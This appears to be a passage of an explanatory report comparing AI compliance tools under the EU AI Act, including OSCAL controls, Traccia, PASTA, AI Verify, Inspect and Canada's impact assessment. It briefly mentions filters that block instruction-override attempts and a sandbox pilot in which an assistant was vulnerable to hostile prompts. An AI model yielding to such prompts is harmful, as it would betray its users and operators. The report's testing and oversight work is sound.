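A simple threshold also does not account for chance variation in the measured ratio. If the model's true impact ratio were 0.82, the measured ratio would still fall below 0.80 in about one month in five, and the model would have about a 93 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. If the true ratio were 0.78, the model would still pass in about one month in five.

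Human approval is difficult to prove. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to act, a trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion over who should check what. The bank's log might show that an employee confirmed a refusal, but not that she thought a colleague had already read the application.

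### Adapting OSCAL to AI

Each governance product stores evidence in its own format, so an auditor's software may not be able to read it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose a shared format based on OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed for cybersecurity. OSCAL files can describe a control, the plan for testing it, the result and any repairs still to be done. One file can refer to several laws and standards, so the bank wouldn't need to document the same bias test separately for each.

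The proposal adds 16 properties for describing controls on AI systems:

| Purpose | Added properties | The bank's control |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Metric, comparison, threshold, and whether to test the data, model or system | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 for the whole system |
| How to check and respond | Severity, life-cycle phase, method, time window, and whether to log, warn or block | High severity; automatic monthly check during operation; warn if it fails |
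| What the control is for | Links to a risk, its treatment, a policy and an objective | Risk of unfair refusals; trial loans to refused applicants; lending policy; equal access to credit |
| Why the bank considers it adequate | Justification for the threshold, criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and record of consultation | The reasons for choosing 0.80 and the people the bank asked |

The software has three layers. The policy layer contains the controls. In the evidence layer, seven automatic probes record details such as the code, the software components and a hash of the data. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the hash. The enforcement layer calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and writes the result in OSCAL. If a test fails, this layer also creates a risk entry and a repair task, and can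 stop the model's training.

The researchers tried this on a simple credit model and a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The first three tests examined the training data, and the last two examined the trained model.

| Test | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad borrowers | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Impact ratio by gender | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
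| Impact ratio by age | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men's and women's selection rates | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The gender gap was small partly because the researchers had reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to combinations of gender and outcome that were rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. They did not reweight for age, so the problem with age remained and the software kept the repair task open.

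These results also show how software can apply a poor test correctly. About 70 per cent of the borrowers in the dataset were good risks, so a model that approved everybody would be about 70 per cent accurate, which would roughly meet the requirement.

The gender result is doubtful too. The software's detailed output gives "positive" rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The researchers don't explain why this differs from 0.818. The "positive" cases also appear to be the bad borrowers, who make up 30 per cent of the dataset. The shares of good borrowers, 64.84 per cent for women and 72.32 per cent for men, give a ratio of 0.90. An auditor who saw only the word "pass" would miss these problems, but one with the saved details could check for them.

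In the second trial, the software tested a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures on CT scans. The controls covered sensitivity, specificity and the Dice coefficient, which measures how closely the model's outline overlaps with a reference outline. The software repeated these checks for patients of different ages and genders and produced 37 records. The researchers don't report the scores, so the trial shows that the format works for another kind of system, but not that the medical model was accurate. They also place the system under Annex III, but AI in medical devices belongs under Annex I, which has the later start date.

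The results files from both trials matched NIST's technical rules for OSCAL, which cover a file's structure but not whether its contents are true. Monitoring after release is only planned, although a control could carry labels for both training and operation so that one file would serve both. The researchers didn't test language models. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software, but the software is open-source, so others can examine it. Regulators would still have to accept the format.

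### Tagging operating logs with legal articles

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects evidence while a system runs. Traccia builds on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what programs do. It can tag each record with the relevant article of the AI Act, such as Article 12 for event logs, Article 14 for human oversight or Article 73 for incidents. An auditor could then request all records tagged Article 14 and receive the reviewers' decisions together with the conversations or applications they concerned.

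The worked example is an assistant that recommends whether to approve loans. The developer registers it as high-risk. Before each request reaches the language model, Traccia blocks attempts to override the assistant's instructions and removes personal details such as email addresses. It then records the model used, the response time, and hashes of the input and output. A person reviews flagged cases and approves or rejects them with comments. Finally, Traccia combines the logs, incidents and reviews into one file with its own hash.

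A hash can reveal that somebody changed a file, but only if the original hash is stored where that person can't alter it. If the bank kept both the file and the hash, a dishonest employee could edit the file and replace the hash with a new one. A hash also can't show whether the record was accurate when it was created.

Replacing personal details with hashes protects customers but can make a decision impossible to reconstruct, because nobody can recover the original text from a hash. The bank would need to keep a secure copy of the full application elsewhere. It would also need to check that Traccia keeps the raw records for at least the six months the Act requires, because the retention period depends on the billing plan.

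A tag shows only that a record is relevant to an article, not that the company has complied with it. If a reviewer approved 200 loans in ten minutes, every approval could still carry the tag for human oversight. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for Traccia's developer, say that the software supports compliance processes but doesn't replace them. They demonstrate the software with an example but don't report whether it makes audits faster or more accurate.

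### PASTA: using a language model to compare a system with the law

Tagging requires a company to know which rules apply. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a language model to help small teams without legal expertise identify them. The user fills in a model card, a structured description of a system covering details such as its purpose, training data and evaluation. In a trial with 12 practitioners, this took 28 minutes on average.

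PASTA stores each law or policy as a table of paragraphs and divides it into short, coherent passages. Three of the policies alone contain more than 74,000 words, so PASTA lowers the cost by skipping comparisons that are unlikely to be informative. The language model compares the system's description with the remaining passages and rates each one's relevance and how far the system may violate it. The user receives a colour-coded chart and suggested changes.

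PASTA checks a system against five policies in under two minutes for about $3. The policies are the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation, laws from California and Colorado, and a Canadian bill that never became law. At that price, a company with 200 systems could check them all every month for about $600 each time.

PASTA's ratings agreed moderately well with those of experts. The correlation was 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for relevance, where 1 means that both put the passages in the same order. Between 87 and 94 per cent of the ratings were within one point of the experts', but one point can be the difference between passing and needing changes. If most passages raise no problem, a tool could also stay close to the experts' ratings most of the time and still miss the few serious violations. These results support using PASTA to decide what a lawyer should read first, but not to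 certify that a system is legal.

PASTA also assesses the description, not the system itself. If the bank's model card lists a monthly staff review of approval rates, but the reviews stopped in March, PASTA cannot detect that.

### Can compliance be automated?

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite a paper arguing that organisations can realistically comply with AI regulation only by using computers. This is persuasive for collecting evidence, because a report compiled by hand may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use. But several of the Act's duties also depend on judgements that a test can't make.

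| Duty | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The bank set a threshold before the test, and the model met it | Whether the threshold is fair and the remaining risk acceptable |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Logs exist and are at least six months old before deletion | Whether they record the right events, and how long the bank will need them |
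| Deployer's oversight (Article 26) | A named person recorded a decision on time | Whether she understood the case and felt free to disagree |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The planned tests ran and the alert reached someone | Whether the plan looks for the harms that matter |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | How many days remain before the deadline | Whether the bank broke the law and the model contributed |

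In the example month, the credit model refused 900 creditworthy applicants in group A and 225 in group B. Given estimates like these, software can calculate how many more creditworthy applicants a lower cut-off would accept, and how many extra borrowers would fall into debt. It can't determine how many creditworthy applicants the bank should be willing to refuse to avoid one default, because that depends on how much weight the bank gives to each harm.

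The OSCAL proposal includes a field for the reasons behind each threshold, to make such choices visible. The software can check only that the field is filled in, so a person has to judge whether the reason is a good one. The proposal's own example gives a weak reason, justifying a European credit control by the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation.

A language model could assess the reasons too, and future models may do so better than most compliance officers. The bank still couldn't leave the whole job to a model, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" (humans). The bank also remains responsible under the Act if its software gives bad advice.

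Software can help show whether human oversight is real. Reading the month's 4,240 refusals at three minutes each would take 212 hours. If the log showed that one employee had confirmed them all in a single afternoon, the bank would know that she hadn't read them. The bank could also insert a few test cases with obvious errors and count how many she caught.

A log can also show that an organisation lowered a standard after failing to meet it. Suppose the bank lowered its minimum impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.75 the day after the model scored 0.76. The model would pass its next test, but a version history would show the old threshold, the date of the change and who approved it, so a regulator could ask that person to explain the change.

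## How do commercial and public tools compare?

The bank could write the software for these duties itself, buy it, or use free tools from public bodies. Among the commercial options, a governance platform keeps an inventory of AI systems, maps them to rules and collects evidence of compliance. A monitoring product records and grades what a running system does, and a testing service is a firm that tests a system for a fee. Public tools range from free test software to a questionnaire that Canadian government departments must complete.

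### Governance platforms

Yang and colleagues, who built PASTA, compared ten commercial platforms. All ten keep a register of AI systems, nine assess risk, eight test models and seven check compliance with particular laws or standards.

The seven tools check compliance in two ways. Credo AI, Collibra, LumeNova and VerifyWise use questionnaires. The bank would register its credit model, answer one set of questions for the EU's AI Act and another for ISO/IEC 42001, and receive a list of gaps. OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta connect to a company's software and run checks automatically. These automated checks only work on an existing system, whereas a questionnaire can reveal problems while the system is still being planned.

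A questionnaire records only what a company believes or claims about its system. Naik and colleagues, who developed the monitoring software Traccia, make this criticism of the governance platforms Credo AI and Holistic AI. They say both platforms document the safeguards a company intends to have but don't check whether those safeguards operate when a customer uses the system.

Published prices vary widely. VerifyWise charges $799 a month, or about $9,600 a year, for five AI systems and two sets of rules. OneTrust costs between about $9,900 and $27,300 a year, depending on the rules covered. Vanta starts at $14,000, Atlan at $100,000, and Collibra's AI product costs $170,000. Credo AI, LumeNova and OpenLayer don't publish prices. Yang and colleagues also list Amazon Bedrock at over $29,000 a month, but that price is for running a language model around the clock and isn't comparable with the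 others.

Usage allowances matter as much as the price. IBM's watsonx.governance costs $36,000 a year for five AI systems, 25 users and 12,000 evaluations. The bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, so 12,000 evaluations would be plenty for a random sample but would cover only 12% of one month's conversations.

These comparisons go out of date quickly and don't always agree with each other. Yang and colleagues list New York's hiring law and a Colorado insurance law among the rules that Credo AI covers. Naik and colleagues omit both laws and add SOC 2, a security standard. A buyer would have to check the vendor's current documentation.

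### Monitoring products

Naik and colleagues compare Traccia with eight other products. Credo AI and Holistic AI are governance platforms. The other six (Arize Phoenix, Langfuse, LangSmith, Braintrust, Maxim AI and Datadog LLM Observability) help engineers test and improve applications built on language models.

Datadog began as a general software monitoring service and now also records what language models do. Its ready-made graders check for hallucinations, toxic language and replies that don't fit their sources, and it can run them on live traffic. Langfuse stores successive versions of a prompt, so the bank could see whether errors rose after someone edited the agent's instructions. It also queues conversations for people to label, and a company can run it on its own servers. Maxim AI has the most ready-made measures, more than thirty, including some for voice systems.

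According to Naik and colleagues, none of the six tools can link its records to the articles of a law. Several vendors hold security certificates, but these cover the vendors' own infrastructure, not their customers' AI systems.

The products also differ in how hard they are to leave. Naik and colleagues rate dependence on the vendor as very high for Datadog, high for LangSmith and medium for Langfuse. A company that leaves a product with its own recording format has to rewrite parts of its application. If the product is built on the shared OpenTelemetry standard, as Traccia is, the company only has to send its records to a different address. The bank would still have to move its staff's reviews and incident reports separately.

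Traccia does well in this comparison, but its developers chose criteria that matter for Traccia's purpose. They give it credit for a check, found in none of the other eight tools, that flags any call to a language model made without a safeguard. The check can show that the bank's agent has an output filter but not that the filter works, since a filter that missed every disclosure of account details would still count as present. The paper acknowledges that Traccia doesn't yet have automatic grading of answers or the queues for human labelling that several rivals offer, and the paper recommends using it alongside other products.

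### Testing services

Testing firms such as PwC, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, which took part in Singapore's schemes, design tests for one application at a time. Some vendors sell both software and tests. Holistic AI, for example, offers a governance platform, the bias audits that New York City requires of employers, and custom audits of a company's AI projects. It describes the New York audits as fully independent. If a company bought the platform and an audit from the same vendor, the auditor would have an interest in finding that the platform had worked.

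Businesses also struggle to choose a qualified tester, and technical testing is still in short supply, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. The Singapore programme announced in May 2026 is meant to help by examining a firm's technical ability and its reliability as a business. Accreditation lasts 12 months. However, the Foundation excludes risks that arise from changes in a system's behaviour or from its connections to other companies' systems. Accreditation would give the bank some reason to trust the firm that tested its agent in March, but no assurance about the agent after the supplier's next update.

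### Test software from Singapore, the UK and the US

Singapore publishes two sets of test software. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* is for traditional models, such as the bank's credit model, and tests fairness, explainability and robustness (whether small changes to the inputs disrupt the results). It also records how the company manages the system. The foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists 85 criteria in 11 checklists. Engineers can run the tests while compliance staff complete the checklists, and the software combines both in one report. The tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they have the same limits as any query-only audit.

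AI Verify doesn't set ethical standards, as the AI Verify Foundation notes in its guide for developers. The software could calculate the bank's impact ratio of 0.76, but the bank would have to decide whether that ratio was acceptable.

Project Moonshot tests applications built on language models. It combines benchmarks (standard sets of questions) with red teaming, and companies can use it before and after release, according to the OECD's *Project Moonshot*. One aim of the Global AI Assurance Pilot was to learn how to develop Moonshot further. For generative AI, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* also includes software that records a company's processes and produces a summary report.

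Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, says the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and should make results easier to reproduce and compare. If testing firms adopted it, the bank could compare one firm's attack success rate with another's. Such comparisons are risky now because each firm defines success differently.

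The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes a testing framework called Inspect. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a scorer. The bank could write 200 requests to block a card, connect the agent to a mock account system, and have the scorer check whether the right card was blocked. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies a shared technical foundation. Hundreds of users have contributed to the framework, which suggests that people find it useful, but the quality of each test still depends on its tasks and scorer.

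In the US, NIST's Dioptra is open-source software that measures how attacks affect a model, such as how far its accuracy falls when someone tampers with its training data. Neither Inspect nor Dioptra is a compliance tool, so the bank would have to work out for itself which legal duty each result is relevant to.

### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has more legal force than any of these. Federal departments must complete it and publish the result for systems that make or support administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, the assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards and consultation, worth up to 77.

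A department adds up its risk points. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0 to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26 to 50% |
| III | High | 51 to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76 to 100% |

Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement in decisions.

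If a Canadian agency used a model like the bank's to decide on public loans and the model scored 90 risk points (53 per cent), it would be rated Level III. The agency would get no deduction with 61 points for safeguards (79 per cent), but 62 points (81 per cent) would lower the risk score to 76.5 (45 per cent). That would move an otherwise identical system to Level II, which has looser requirements.

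The guide's rule for unknown answers, which is to choose the lowest-scoring option, is also questionable. It is cautious for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk, a department gets a lower risk score if it doesn't know the answer. If the agency couldn't answer data questions worth six points, its risk score would be 84 instead of 90, which is just under 50 per cent, and the model would again drop to Level II.

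The score describes the system's design and use, so it wouldn't change if the model's accuracy fell sharply. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the design stage, repeat it before launch, and then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The guide suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV.

The main benefit may be publication. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration ministry. For lawyers who represent immigrants, these were the main public source of information about the ministry's automated systems. A supporting document published with one assessment helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system sorted work permit applicants, which a score would not have shown.

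### A European kit for supervised tests

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In a sandbox, a company tests a system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market, and receives an official exit report. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for the technical part of this work.

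The company first fills in a form about its system. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the company can correct. A tester then picks from a catalogue of currently ten tests, which cover language models and traditional machine learning. The software stores all the results in one format and prepares different views for engineers, lawyers and the regulator. A bank could run it on its own servers, so customer data needn't leave the bank.

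The developers have used only part of the system in a real sandbox. The pilot tested an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps companies write the data protection assessments that EU law requires. The assistant was vulnerable to some prompts in a standard hostile set, but did better on a second run after the start-up added safeguards. Buscemi and colleagues don't give the success rates that would show how much it improved. The software's report became an appendix to the official exit report. However, the developers ran the tests outside the new software and imported the results, and the pilot produced no tamper-evident log.

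The language model that writes the profile sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out affected groups, and nobody has measured how often. A company that influences the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving out the difficult ones. The software can't prevent this, but its report lists which tests were run, so a regulator can see what is missing.

Buscemi and colleagues rate their software and six other tools or methods against 11 requirements they drew up themselves. Like Naik and colleagues, they rate their own product highly, giving it full marks on eight requirements, five of which the pilot hadn't put to use. They consider AI Verify the closest to their purpose, but found no documented way for it to combine results from arbitrary outside tools.

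They also rate COMPL-AI, a research tool that turns the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks for language models. Of the tools they examined, it is the most closely tied to the Act, but its tests are fixed and reflect its creators' reading of the law. It also tests only the language model, whereas the bank needs to test its whole agent.

### The tools side by side

In the table, "none reported" means that the comparisons by Yang, Naik, Buscemi and their colleagues mention no test of the tool's own accuracy.

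| Tool | What it measures | Where the evidence comes from | Continuous use | Open method | Published validation | Price | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance platforms | Risk and compliance, often with model tests | Questionnaires or connected software | Some products | Usually not | None reported | About $9,600 to $170,000 a year where published | None by itself |
| Monitoring products | Errors, speed and cost | The running system | Yes | Varies | None reported | Varies | None by itself |
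| Testing services | Whatever client and tester agree | Tests of the application | Usually one project at a time | Varies | Singapore accredits firms, not results | Varies by project | Can supply New York's required audit |
| AI Verify | Fairness, explainability, robustness, management | Model tests and checklists | Can be rerun | Yes | None reported | Free | Voluntary |
| Moonshot and Inspect | Language models and applications | Test runs | Can be rerun | Yes | Depends on the test chosen | Free | Voluntary |
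| Canada's assessment | Likely impact of automated decisions | Questionnaire | Scheduled reviews | Yes | None in the official guide | Free | Compulsory for federal departments |
| EU sandbox configurator | Depends on the tests chosen | Test runs and checklists | Can be rerun | Yes | One partial pilot | Free | Can support an official exit report |
| COMPL-AI | Language models against 18 requirements | Benchmarks | Can be rerun | Yes | None reported | Free | None |

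PASTA is an exception to the lack of validation, since Yang and colleagues compared its ratings with those of experts.

### What two earlier reviews found

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, which some tools applied outside US employment, and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME.

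Andrews reported this as "critical flaws" in more than a third of the tools, which overstates the finding. India's government think tank, for example, had referred to SHAP and LIME only briefly, which is less serious than releasing software that relies on them. Still, the review showed how a doubtful measure such as the four-fifths rule spreads. The University of Chicago's Aequitas software uses the rule, and Singapore's financial regulator mentioned Aequitas in its own method for assessing fairness.

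Kaye and Dixon found the same measures in at least 12 entries in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* (Andrews says 15). An OECD official agreed with their concerns but said the organisation couldn't vet every tool. The catalogue's current page says staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity and remove entries not updated for two years, but a disclaimer at the bottom says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". Holistic AI called its products "approved tools" when it announced that the catalogue had accepted them. Buyers shouldn't treat a listing as evidence of quality.

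Canada has changed its questionnaire more substantially. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, while the current version has 65 and 41. Kaye reports that a 2023 update required departments to examine effects on particular groups, such as those defined by age or gender. The officials in charge told her that the assessments had improved since 2019, especially where lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with the IT staff. Kaye's later study of tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025), concludes that some faults may appear only once people use a tool.

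Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, classified a wider range of tools, covering 390 that auditors could use, from software to checklists. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out or support audits. Their categories overlap, and the counts in their text and table differ slightly, but in both, more than 180 tools helped set or manage standards and more than 110 measured performance. About 45 helped auditors discover harms, about a dozen supported campaigns for change, and only two helped communicate an audit's results.

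Many of the standards tools were statements of principle, and only 8 per cent included code or data. Auditors wanted more specific guidance. Some found the available checklists too vague, while others complained that the checklists covered little besides fairness.

Auditors complained most about access to data. One at a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." When companies offer access, they often ask what the auditor plans to study, which gives them a chance to prepare. Auditors can instead collect data from outside, for example with programs that copy information from a website, but journalists said these programs break constantly. Better measuring software solves neither problem. An outside auditor with a free copy of AI Verify still couldn't test a bank's credit model unless the bank let her query it.

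The survey stopped collecting tools in September 2023, and newer ones fill some of the gaps. The EU configurator prepares separate reports for different readers, a kind of communication help that was scarce. But it works inside a supervised sandbox, so it does little for an auditor the company has not invited.

### What a fair test of the tools would need

The comparisons by Yang, Naik, Buscemi and their colleagues mainly cover features and don't show which product would find the most faults in the same system. To find out for its agent, the bank could build a copy of it with invented customers and collect 2,200 conversations. Experts would confirm that 200 contained an error and 2,000 did not. Each vendor would get the same records and the same setup time, but wouldn't be told which conversations contained errors.

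Suppose product A finds 160 of the 200 errors and product B finds 144. As in a name-swap test, the bank should compare only the errors that one product finds and the other misses. If A alone finds 26 and B alone finds 10, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bank also has to count false alarms. Say A wrongly flags 3 per cent of the sound conversations and B flags 1 per cent. In a normal month, 2,400 of the agent's 100,000 conversations contain an error, so the results would be:

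| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1,920 | 1,728 |
| False alarms | 2,928 | 976 |
| Conversations for staff to check | 4,848 | 2,704 |
| Reading time at three minutes each | 242 hours | 135 hours |

Product A would find 192 more errors a month than Product B and take 107 more hours of staff time. B would be the better choice if most of the extra errors were wrong opening hours, but A might be better if they included disclosures of account details. A fair test would therefore report results for each kind of error and include the cost of staff time in the price.

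Errors that testers plant could be easier to find than real ones, so some of the test errors should come from past incidents. The testers should also introduce a fault partway through the test, such as an outdated price list, and measure how long each product takes to raise an alarm.

Questionnaires need a different test. The bank could prepare two versions of its credit model with identical paperwork, and alter one to refuse more people in group B. A platform that relies only on written answers would have to give both versions the same rating, which would show buyers that it can't replace a test of the model. It might still be the best at identifying which laws apply, and testers could check that against the judgement of several lawyers.

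### Paying for support or inspecting the method

The best argument for commercial products is that they save work. An organisation with 200 AI systems needs one inventory, connections to the software its engineers already use, someone to call when an alert fails, and someone to follow changes in the law. Vanta, for example, covers more than 35 sets of rules. Users of public tools have to do this work themselves. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that they had to "find open source tools and put them together ourselves", which takes expertise. If an engineer at €60 an hour spent 25 hours a month maintaining free tools, the bank would pay €18,000 a year, more than the cheapest platforms charge.

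The best argument for public tools is that outsiders can check how they work. Buscemi and colleagues argue that a regulator can't properly supervise a test carried out with software it isn't allowed to inspect. The World Privacy Forum's review supports this argument, because Kaye and Dixon could find the four-fifths rule in public tools only where governments had published their methods. Yang and colleagues note that commercial platforms typically keep their methods confidential, so nobody can do the same count for them. Finding faults in public tools therefore doesn't show that commercial tools have fewer.

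Making a tool's source code public only helps if someone examines it. Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are both open-source, yet both helped spread the four-fifths rule. The choice also isn't strictly between companies and governments, since IBM wrote AI Fairness 360 and then gave it away.

Being able to check a result matters more to the bank than who wrote the software. Suppose a vendor's dashboard shows an impact ratio of 0.82 for a month, but the bank calculates 0.76 from its own log. The vendor may have averaged three months, left out applicants who hadn't stated their group, or made a mistake. The bank can find out only if its contract entitles it to the formula, the software version and the records behind the figure. It should insist on those terms before it compares prices, and use a free tool to recalculate a few of the vendor's results each year.
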